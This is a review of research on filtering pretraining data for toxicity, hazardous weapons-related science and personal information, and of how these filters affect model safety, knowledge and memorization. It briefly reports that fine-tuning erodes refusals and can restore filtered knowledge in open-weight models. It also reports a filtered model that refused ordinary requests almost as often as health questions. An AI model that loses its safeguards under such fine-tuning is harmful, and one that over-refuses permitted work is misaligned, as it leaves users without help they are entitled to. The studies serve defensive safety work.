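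In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a rubric that rates how suitable a page is for a general audience, including children. A page qualifies for a score by meeting any one of its criteria, and it gets the highest score it qualifies for.

| Score | Examples of what earns it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for any audience |
| 1 | "Damn", mild romance, a mention of alcohol |
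| 2 | Minor insults, medical advice without a disclaimer, a brief mention of political or religious beliefs |
| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, a brief mention of weapons or crimes |
| 4 | Slurs, conspiracy theories, encouragement of self-harm |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for illegal acts, private personal information |

Keeping only pages with a score of 0 is much stricter than removing abuse. It would exclude most love stories and any news report that mentions a crime or someone's politics.

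GPT-4o-mini rated a sample of pages for harmfulness, and two smaller models then scored the corpus. The team used the higher of their two scores to catch more harmful text, at the risk of more false alarms. Some of the other models they tried scored harmless pages far too high. Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses because it contained a joke about radiation from the sun. A small Qwen model gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, citing "illegal activity".

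### Less toxic writing, worse recognition of toxicity

Longpre and colleagues ran the first large experiment on what such filters do to a model. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and the Pile that differed in age, sources or filtering. Their toxicity filters removed documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

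The researchers tested each model in three ways. To measure toxic writing, they had it continue prompts and counted the continuations that Perspective rated as toxic. To measure recognition of toxicity, they trained it further on examples of hateful and offensive text, then tested whether it could identify new ones. They also trained and tested it on question answering in seven categories, from biomedicine to common sense. The table shows percentage changes relative to a model trained on unfiltered C4.

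| Filter | Text kept | Toxic writing | Recognition of toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (least toxic removed) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
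| C4 blocklist | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | not given |

Stricter filtering made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. Perspective both filtered the training text and scored the output, so the measured fall in toxic writing may be larger than readers would judge it to be. With the strictest filter, the recognition score fell only from 91.2 to 89.4 on a general collection of offensive posts, but from 84.2 to 75.6 on a collection that people had written to fool hate-speech detectors. A model that has seen little abuse can apparently still learn to spot the obvious kind but has more trouble with disguised abuse, which matters to companies that use language models to moderate forums.

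The blocklist was less efficient than the Perspective classifier. On C4, it reduced toxic writing about as much as Perspective did at a threshold of 0.7, but removed about 50% more text. The same was true on the Pile, where its closest match was Perspective at a threshold of 0.5.

The filtered models may have done worse at question answering simply because they had less text to learn from, as Longpre and colleagues point out. Researchers can test this by removing the same amount of harmless text instead. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports such a test on very small models, using a corpus in which 3.4% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences slightly lowered performance and clearly reduced bias. Deleting as many harmless sentences lowered performance equally but reduced bias less. The drop in performance in that experiment therefore came from having a smaller corpus,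 rather than from losing anything useful that toxic text had taught the model. Developers with text to spare could replace what they remove, but that might not restore the model's ability to recognize toxicity.

Longpre and colleagues also tested the quality classifier that Google used for its PaLM model, which takes Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as its reference set. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of C4 raised question-answering scores by 2.5% on average, and even removing 54% raised them by 0.7%. The exception was questions about books, where the strictest filter lowered the score by 6.7%. Filtering also improved recognition of toxicity by up to 1.8%.

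Quality filtering also made the models write 7–11% more toxic text. This may be partly because quality and toxicity overlap. In the Pile, books scored high on quality and also contained the most profane and sexual text. But this overlap doesn't explain why removing the highest-quality text from C4 also increased toxic writing, by 9.7%. The finding is also weakened by a slight difference in the scores for unfiltered C4 between the two sets of experiments. With the baseline from the toxicity experiments, the increase from quality filtering would be 3–6%.

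### Adding toxic text on purpose

Developers rarely release a base model as a finished product, so it also matters how well post-training can correct it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suspected that removing toxic text makes this correction harder. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on the same amount of C4 text, about 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussion. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the training text, in steps of five percentage points.

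Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. It represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space that these numbers define. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for all j ≠ i

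Here each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another concept's direction. When entanglement is high, pushing the model away from toxicity also disturbs another concept.

The researchers first trained a toy model that had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions. Spreading the features as evenly as possible would give an average entanglement of 0.43, but common features had an entanglement of about 0.8. A rare feature started out more entangled, then fell toward that level as the researchers added examples of it. By analogy, a language model that has seen little toxic text may store toxicity in almost the same direction as some unrelated, useful concept.

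Experiments on language models gave some support to this idea. The team trained simple classifiers to detect toxic statements from the activity of individual attention heads, the components that relate words in a passage to one another. On average, these classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan text than on the clean model. That gain is small, but the model trained on 4chan also had more heads whose classifiers were highly accurate, and those heads are the most useful for correcting its behaviour.

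The team then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Steering shifts the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer the better of two answers. The table compares the clean model with one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is Perspective's rating, from 0 to 100, on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. Loss is measured on ordinary web text.

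| Treatment | Clean model: toxicity | Clean model: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

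Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic, as Longpre and colleagues also found. After every treatment it was less toxic than the clean model, much less with DPO and steering but only slightly less with supervised fine-tuning. With steering, toxicity was lowest at a 10% share of 4chan text and rose again above that.

Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general predictions more than the clean model's, so it is slightly fairer to compare the models at similar loss than at equal steering strength. Loss was nearly 2.9 for both the 4chan model with medium steering, which had a toxicity score of 8.2, and the clean model with strong steering, which scored 19.8. On another prompt set, RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model scored 14.3 and the clean model 13.3, so the 4chan model's advantage disappeared. With weak steering, the 4chan model did better on both sets, and its loss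 barely increased.

A drawback of the method is that users of open-weight models can turn steering off, which leaves them with a more toxic model than if the developers had left 4chan out. A model also may not always need to see a subject in pretraining to behave well on it later. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining and could still align the resulting models on medical subjects. Abuse may be different, because a model has to recognise it to avoid it.

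### Removing harmful text or putting it in context

Maini and colleagues tried to teach a model about harmful subjects without showing it raw abuse. They used a language model to rewrite pages with scores of 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive. They turned pages with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues into articles on ethics. They also inserted a marker at random points in unsafe passages, so that the model learned to predict the marker near harmful text. When the model writes, a search procedure considers several continuations at each step and drops the half most likely to lead to the marker.

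The team trained models of 1.7 billion parameters, adding these measures one at a time. After post-training with safety examples, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. To see how well the refusals lasted, the team trained the models further on school mathematics problems, which is known to weaken refusals even though the problems are unrelated to safety.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests fulfilled after mathematics training |
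|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With articles on ethics added | 20.0% |
| With markers and the search procedure | 8.4% |

Removal alone made the model slightly less safe, and each addition made it safer. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model which has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. But keeping only pages with a score of 0 removes far more than unsafe text, so the lack of unsafe text may not be why the model became less safe. Besides restoring context, the additions included refusal dialogues, which train the model directly on what the test measures and probably account for some of the improvement.

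They also warn that training only on safe pages risks losing facts, but the average score over their nine tests of knowledge and reasoning was 42.7% with safe pages only and 42.8% with unfiltered text. Those tests rarely cover sensitive subjects, however, and rewriting can lose facts too. One original page was a caption to a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version opens with a child asking a parent about a picture "from a long time ago", and the published excerpt mentions neither the place nor the year.

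Other evidence on rewriting is mixed. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting toxic training text largely kept its meaning and made models less toxic. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, rewriting toxic sentences slightly improved performance but reduced bias much less than deleting them did, perhaps because the model that rewrote them introduced its own biases.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested when to introduce the same materials. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model received the rewritten pages, refusals and markers from the start. Others had only safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, and one had only safe pages throughout.

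With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that began receiving the extra safety material after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and the least safe was the one that never received it. After further training on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. With the search procedure that avoids the marker, starting at the beginning worked best, probably because the model had more time to learn what the marker means. Starting later also meant less safety material in total, so timing and amount changed together. But the model with the most safety material was not always the safest, so amount alone can't explain the results.

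On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the model trained only on safe pages answered 6.0% of questions correctly, while the model that had the extra material from the start answered 12.7%. This gap looks like the loss of facts that Maini and colleagues warned about, but in their experiment, adding rewritten pages lowered the TriviaQA score from 34.6% to 33.0%. It is unclear from these results whether safety filtering removes facts that a model needs.

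### Why the results seem to conflict

Longpre and colleagues found that filtering makes a model less toxic, while Maini and colleagues found that training only on safe pages makes it less safe. These findings are compatible because the experiments measured different behaviour at different stages. Longpre and colleagues counted abusive wording in text from base models, while Maini and colleagues counted the harmful requests that an assistant fulfilled after further training. A polite, convincing scam email counts as a failure only in the second experiment.

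The timing study tested base models on harmful requests, and the model trained only on safe pages did worst. But Sam and colleagues compared it with models that had learned from refusals and rewritten pages, not with one trained on unfiltered text. Their result shows that adding such material is better than removal alone, but not whether removal alone is worse than no filtering.

Researchers disagree about what should replace the missing text. Li and colleagues would leave some raw abuse in the corpus and correct the model afterwards, which makes the base model more toxic. With Maini and colleagues' full set of measures, the base model completed 11% of harmful prompts, compared with 44% for one trained on unfiltered text. Nobody has tested both approaches on the same model. Maini and colleagues' result is more useful to a company that releases base models, since users may skip any later correction.

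It is also uncertain whether large models trained on filtered text lack examples of abuse. Mendu and colleagues estimate that 0.3% of FineWeb pages promote hate or violence. If those pages are of average length, they contain about 45 billion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. The best model in the 4chan experiment was trained on about 2 billion tokens of forum posts, but they made up 10% of its training text. Ordinary filters leave more than enough toxic text if the amount determines how well a model learns the concept, but if the share matters, a large model could have the same problem as the small one trained on clean text.

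## Can filtering keep dangerous knowledge out of a model without harming nearby subjects?

Toxicity filters target abusive or sexual text, which often stands out by its wording. Some developers also want to keep out knowledge that could help people make weapons, but text containing it may be polite, accurate and scholarly. A paper on how a disease spreads can help vaccine researchers as well as someone who wants to cause harm. As *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out, hazardous and harmless science share vocabulary, concepts and causal explanations, so keywords alone can't separate them. The main risk is that filtering out hazardous science makes the model worse at ordinary biology, chemistry and medicine.

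Not every developer filters dangerous knowledge out of its pretraining data. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work. Other companies say they remove hazardous text, but the documents they publish with their models often omit how much they removed, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

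### Finding dangerous text that is well written

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They had no labelled examples, so they used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. The harmless documents answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and the harmful ones answered questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to such weapons.

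The team compared six ways of telling the two kinds of document apart. The cheapest counted names from a list of sensitive terms. Others used fastText, or checked whether a document was much easier to predict for a model specialised in harmful text than for an ordinary model. The most accurate method used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to classify each document according to written rules, and reached an F1 score of 0.96. Running Claude on a whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team chose a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

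Combining the small model with the list of names brought no consistent benefit. Adding Claude as a second check backfired, producing a model that scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the machine-written documents on which Claude had done well.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter for text about potentially hazardous biology. They compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms by having Llama 3.3 70B extract them from about 15,000 papers. Any document containing two or more of these terms went to a fine-tuned classifier, which judged the full text. Over 91% of documents never reached the classifier, so the filter added less than 1% to the training computation.

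The team also used the list alone as a stricter filter. In a test, it caught 98% of the documents on the targeted topics, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on those topics. It removed 8.4% of documents from the pretraining corpus. If the team had removed only those that the classifier also scored above 0.5, the figure would have been 0.9%. By that standard, about nine in ten of the documents the list removed were acceptable.

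The team set the classifier's threshold at about 0.01, so it removed documents with even a slight chance of being hazardous. The removed documents include a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease, a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. The list of terms includes "microcephaly", a condition present at birth, and "immunosuppressive therapies", which transplant patients need. The filter could therefore also remove a parent's or patient's account of an illness if it used two listed terms.

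### What the filtered models no longer knew

Chen and colleagues pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction that Anthropic reports. The model trained on unfiltered text scored only slightly above guessing, so the experiment can't show how much filtering would lower a highly capable model's score.

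At the chosen threshold, the filter did not significantly reduce performance on general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, code or prose. The mathematics results were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. When the filter was too strict, performance fell mainly in chemistry and biology.

O'Brien and colleagues trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens and tested them on WMDP's biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they first dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. In a separate version, the model was given only the question, and the option it assigned the highest probability counted as its answer. The table shows accuracy on both versions and on four general tests. PIQA covers everyday physical common sense, and LAMBADA involves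 predicting the last word of a passage from a novel.

| Filter | WMDP, options shown | WMDP, options hidden | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| List only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| List, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
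| List and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their general scores mostly held up, though MMLU fell by 1.7 points when the team filtered with the list alone. A difference this small may be chance. LAMBADA rose by 7 points with one of the filters, and there is no obvious reason why removing biology would help a model finish passages from novels.

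### How long the gap lasts

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of papers on the removed topics. The filtered models still knew less about those topics after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had failed within several hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful subjects, but this fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge filtered out of the models.

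Other measurements suggest that filtering is much less durable. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training text of a 1-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The measure probably explains part of the difference, because a model can predict medical papers better by learning their style and vocabulary, but answering exam questions requires facts. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much training either. They expect attackers to have more trouble obtaining suitable data than computing power.

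A filtered model can also use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the removed topics, and the filtered models did well when given paper abstracts containing the answers. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts. This limit of filtering could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could connect the model to a database of sensitive science for vetted users only.

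Filtering out facts seems to work better than filtering out abusive text. Removing abusive text did not, on its own, make models refuse harmful requests more reliably. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small part of the corpus, while a tendency to insult people or comply with bad requests doesn't depend on any particular fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

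### Removing tokens instead of whole documents

A paper on plant genetics may have one paragraph about a disease, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole paper. Rathi and Radford tested removing only the relevant tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and used biology as the nearby subject to protect.

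Nobody had labelled medical text token by token, so the researchers identified medical tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They had a language model describe each feature of a 9-billion-parameter Google model and kept 600 that concerned medicine. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features unusually strongly (four standard deviations above the mean). Neighbouring tokens then also counted if they activated at least one, so that the label covered all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

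This was too slow for a whole corpus, so Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier on the labels. It combines a model that reads left to right with one that reads right to left, because the words on both sides help show whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. During pretraining, the researchers either masked the medical tokens, leaving them in the input but not training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

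They measured the effect as a compute slowdown. They took the filtered model's loss on medical text and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

slowdown = computation used by the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. In other words, 99.99% of the computation was wasted as far as medicine was concerned. This does not mean that the model's predictions were 7,000 times worse. Loss falls slowly as computation C grows, roughly in proportion to C^(−α), so

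slowdown = (filtered loss / unfiltered loss)^(1/α)

If α were 0.1, an invented value, a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss 1.4 times as high, and a 7,000-fold slowdown a loss 2.4 times as high. The 7,000-fold figure also seems to involve extrapolation, because the largest model used only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest. It was about 30 times the size, and Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to model size.

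The slowdown grew with model size for both methods. On two medical exams, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored about as well as guessing. When users asked health questions, the models rarely generated an answer such as "I don't know." One question was how to tell a cold from Covid. The answer from the model trained with document filtering was that a cold typically occurs when the temperature is below 40°F.

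### Filtering with imperfect labels

Even the best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random, a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold can compensate, but it removes much harmless text along with nearly all the medical text. This hurt larger models less because they could learn the harmless subjects from what remained, but performance still fell on everything.

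Labels can be coarse, since a classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents was only slightly worse at picking out medical tokens than one trained on token-level labels. Token classifiers also became more accurate than the weaker model that labeled their training data, while document classifiers did not. Both findings would help in subjects where detailed labels are hard to get. A filter that began 40% of the way through training was about a tenth as effective as one used from the start.

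### What it costs nearby subjects

Token filtering should harm nearby subjects less than document filtering because it discards less of their text. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. If the documents were of average length, document filtering would discard 9% of the corpus unnecessarily. It would also miss many medical tokens, since 77% of all documents contained at least one. In 521-million-parameter models, token filtering harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did for the same harm to performance on medicine. The test may favour token filtering slightly, because Rathi and Radford had removed medical tokens from the biology papers with the same labelling method they used to train their filter.

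Glarou and Jaggi compared the two methods independently. The table shows how much each raised a model's loss on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with no filtering.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filter: medicine | Document filter: biology | Token filter: medicine | Token filter: biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +2.39 | +0.80 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | +2.47 | +0.61 |
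| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +2.61 | +0.72 |
| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +3.04 | +1.01 |

Token filtering did about twice as much damage as document filtering to both medicine and biology. With either method, the loss on medicine rose about three to four times as much as the loss on biology. Glarou and Jaggi did not adjust the two filters to do equal damage to medicine, so their results neither confirm nor refute Rathi and Radford's claim that token filtering harms biology less. A document filter strict enough to match the token filter's damage to medicine might have harmed biology more than the token filter did.

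Filtering out one subject appears to do more harm to closely related subjects than to distant ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology articles from Wikipedia and trained a 254-million-parameter model on the rest. Its predictions got worse on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and worse still when they removed articles on those subjects too. Its predictions on culture, history and geography improved because those subjects made up a larger share of its training.

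Filtering can leave nearby subjects almost unharmed when the dangerous data is easier to separate from the rest. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models trained on protein sequences instead of prose. The models got worse at predicting viral proteins, and this effect grew with model size, but their loss on other proteins barely changed. Databases record which organism a protein comes from, so the team knew exactly what to remove. Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost ability with modest computing resources. In computer security, dangerous knowledge is likely to be very hard to separate, because offensive hacking and defence are closely intertwined, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes.

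### Side effects that nobody measured

None of these experiments measured the variety of the models' output or compared their writing across genres or styles. Chen and colleagues' prose test measured only how well a model predicts existing prose. O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice tests and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies a single word. They acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

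Rathi and Radford came closest, by having their models write answers to general requests. Claude judged the answers for relevance, coherence and correctness, and filtering lowered the scores very slightly. But a model could get full marks on all three while giving much the same answer every time. Rathi and Radford did find one side effect outside medicine when they taught the models to refuse health questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, while the one trained with token removal learned to tell the two apart better than an unfiltered model did.

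The effect on coverage also depends on who chooses which subjects to filter. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of safety methods, warns that the same filters can suppress any information a developer considers unwanted. A government could use them to remove a political subject, and benchmarks in science and common sense would probably not reveal the omission.

Narrow filters for hazardous science seem unlikely to make a model's stories or jokes more alike, since they keep over 90% of documents. Anyone could easily test this guess by giving the same creative prompts to the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues have released, then counting the distinct answers.

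## How is personal information removed, and how much privacy does that buy?

Personal information appears throughout a pretraining corpus, in forum signatures, staff pages and computer code, whereas hazardous biology makes up only a small part of it. A model that memorizes someone's phone number can later output it to a stranger. Developers therefore try to remove such details before training or to stop the model from memorizing them.

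Earlier work summarised in *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (Joshi and Smith, 2025) shows that models are more likely to memorize strings they see many times. They also tend to memorize strings they can't predict any other way. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on invented job applications, each with a portal number determined by other details in the application through a hidden rule. When the rule was easy, the models learned it and memorized almost no individual numbers, but when it was too hard, they memorized which number belonged to which applicant. Real phone numbers follow no such rule, so a model can only predict one reliably by memorizing it.

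### How often models repeat personal information

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested whether Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, repeats personal information from its training data. They searched the Pile for email addresses, IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) and North American phone numbers. They checked 1,000 of the matches by hand, and 483 were genuine. For each genuine match, they gave the model up to 80 tokens of the preceding text and had it continue with the most likely token at each step.

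The model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6% of the 483 exactly, and the one with 160 million reproduced 2.7%.

| | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 2.3% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 4.7% | 7.9% | 14.2% |
| Phone numbers | 1.4% | 2.1% | 4.2% |

The figures for phone numbers are uncertain because 4.2% is only six phone numbers. Larger models clearly memorized more email and IP addresses. But model size may matter less in fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that it had no consistent effect when they stopped training at the point where the model did best on held-out text.

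This test measures what a model has memorized better than what an attacker could learn, because someone who can supply the exact words before an email address has often seen the page it came from. Shorter prompts still worked to some extent. With only ten tokens of context, the largest model's answers had an average similarity of 0.34 to the correct string, where 1 is an exact copy.

### How much of the leakage is guesswork

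A model can also produce a correct email address without having memorized it. If the prompt mentions Maria Lopez, marialopez@gmail.com is a reasonable guess. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of the answer each prompt gives away:

cue overlap = length of the longest run of characters shared by prompt and answer / length of the answer

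For Maria Lopez, the overlap is about 0.5. Luo and colleagues tested multilingual models of up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages, prompting them with the 100 tokens before each email address or phone number. The largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The overlap averaged 0.90 for the email addresses it reproduced and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, it averaged 0.85 for those reproduced and 0.18 for those missed. Almost none of the correct answers came from prompts with an overlap below 0.5. Many of the correct phone numbers came after a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two.

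The models could also complete addresses that were not in their training data, as long as the prompt contained strong cues. This is good evidence that they were guessing addresses rather than reproducing memorized ones.

Some of the 13.6% that Subramani and colleagues found is probably guesswork too, since they counted every exact match, regardless of how much of the answer could be guessed from the prompt. But guessing can't explain the whole difference between the studies. Even before Luo and colleagues controlled for cues, their largest model reproduced only about one email address in a hundred, compared with one in five for the largest Pythia model. The models, training texts and selection of examples all differed, so near-zero memorization in one family of models does not establish near-zero memorization in the other. Researchers could test whether it holds there by calculating the cue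 overlap for the 483 checked examples.

Another way to separate memorization from guessing is to compare two models. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues split a dataset in half, trained one model on each half and compared the probabilities that the two models gave to a secret from the first half:

advantage = average over the secret's tokens of [ln p(token | first model) − ln p(token | second model)]

An address that is easy to guess gets a high probability from both models, so the difference is close to zero. A large difference means the first model learned something from that record. Using this and related measures, the researchers found that fine-tuned models memorized personal details, and that stopping training early removed much, but not all, of the memorization.

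The distinction matters for filtering. Deleting Maria Lopez's email address from the corpus prevents a model from memorizing it, but not from guessing it.

### Finding and replacing identifiers

The fastest way to find personal information is with a regular expression, a pattern that describes the form of a string. A simple one for email addresses matches some characters, an @ sign, more characters, a full stop and a short ending such as "com". Trained recognisers, such as Microsoft's Presidio, also use the surrounding words, so they can find names and street addresses too. Subramani and colleagues describe these tools as slightly more accurate than regular expressions but far too slow for a pretraining corpus.

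Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) made the same choice for Dolma, their three-trillion-token corpus, as did Penedo and colleagues for FineWeb. Names and home addresses therefore remain in both corpora, and phone numbers also remain in FineWeb.

| Text | What the developers search for | What they do with a match |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Email addresses, public IP addresses | Replace it |
| Dolma, web pages | Email addresses, IP addresses, phone numbers | Replace it if the page has up to five, otherwise delete the page |
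| Dolma, Reddit posts | The same | Delete the whole post |
| Dolma, computer code | The same, plus passwords and other secrets | Treat personal information as on web pages, and delete any file with a secret |

Redacting a recipe blog that lists a contact address removes only the address. Soldaini and colleagues delete Reddit posts that contain personal information, because many posts are short. In their web data, they redacted 0.02% of documents and deleted 0.001%. If those shares applied to the 3.7 billion web documents in the finished corpus, about 750,000 pages would be redacted and 37,000 deleted. The team trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on different versions of the data, and the choice between redaction and deletion made no difference to benchmark scores. They had expected this because so few pages were affected.

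Excluding whole sites, such as directories of people's addresses, removes personal details that pattern matching would miss. Like safety filters that ban sites, it works badly for sites that mix personal details with other text. For example, excluding a forum because its members sign posts with their phone numbers would also remove all their conversations.

### Removing repeated details

Deduplication reduces the number of times a model sees the same string. Joshi and Smith tested this by fine-tuning a model on 10,000 emails from Enron, an energy company whose staff emails became public. One address appeared 879 times. Removing email headers that contained repeated addresses reduced the number of addresses the model leaked by 69%, but raised its perplexity by 24%. Keeping the first occurrence of each address and replacing later ones with invented addresses in the same format reduced leakage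 by 81% and raised perplexity by only 5.7%, probably because it kept more of the surrounding text. However, an invented address may belong to a real person.

Ordinary deduplication is less precise because it compares documents or long passages, not individual details. FineWeb's version is likely to remove one of two pages if they share at least 75% of their five-word sequences. It would miss a phone number that appears on fifty otherwise different pages.

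More thorough deduplication can also lower benchmark scores. To build FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies within each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots, which left 20 trillion tokens. Keeping only one copy of each web address across all the snapshots removed another 71.5% of the tokens, so most of the 20 trillion tokens came from addresses that Common Crawl had visited more than once. Models trained on the smaller version scored worse, so they kept the repeats. A personal page that stayed online for years may therefore appear in FineWeb many times. They did not test how the repeats affected memorization.

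### Removing one person's details can expose another's

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that removing only some personal information can have an unexpected effect. They inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, using each address once, and fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on the result. They then gave the model 25,000 short prompts from Common Crawl and collected the training addresses it produced.

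Next, they deleted those addresses from the training text, fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-2 and repeated the same prompts. The new model leaked addresses that the first had not. They repeated the process, and it took four rounds before the prompts produced no more addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Two training runs on the same data can differ slightly by chance, so the researchers also retrained five models without deleting anything. In every comparison, deletion exposed more new addresses than retraining alone.

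The newly exposed addresses had been close to leaking from the start. The original model gave them a low perplexity, similar to the addresses it leaked and lower than those that never leaked. Because the model always chose the likeliest token, each prompt could produce only one continuation, so a strongly memorized address could keep a slightly less strongly memorized one from appearing. Once the researchers deleted the first address, the second could become the likeliest continuation.

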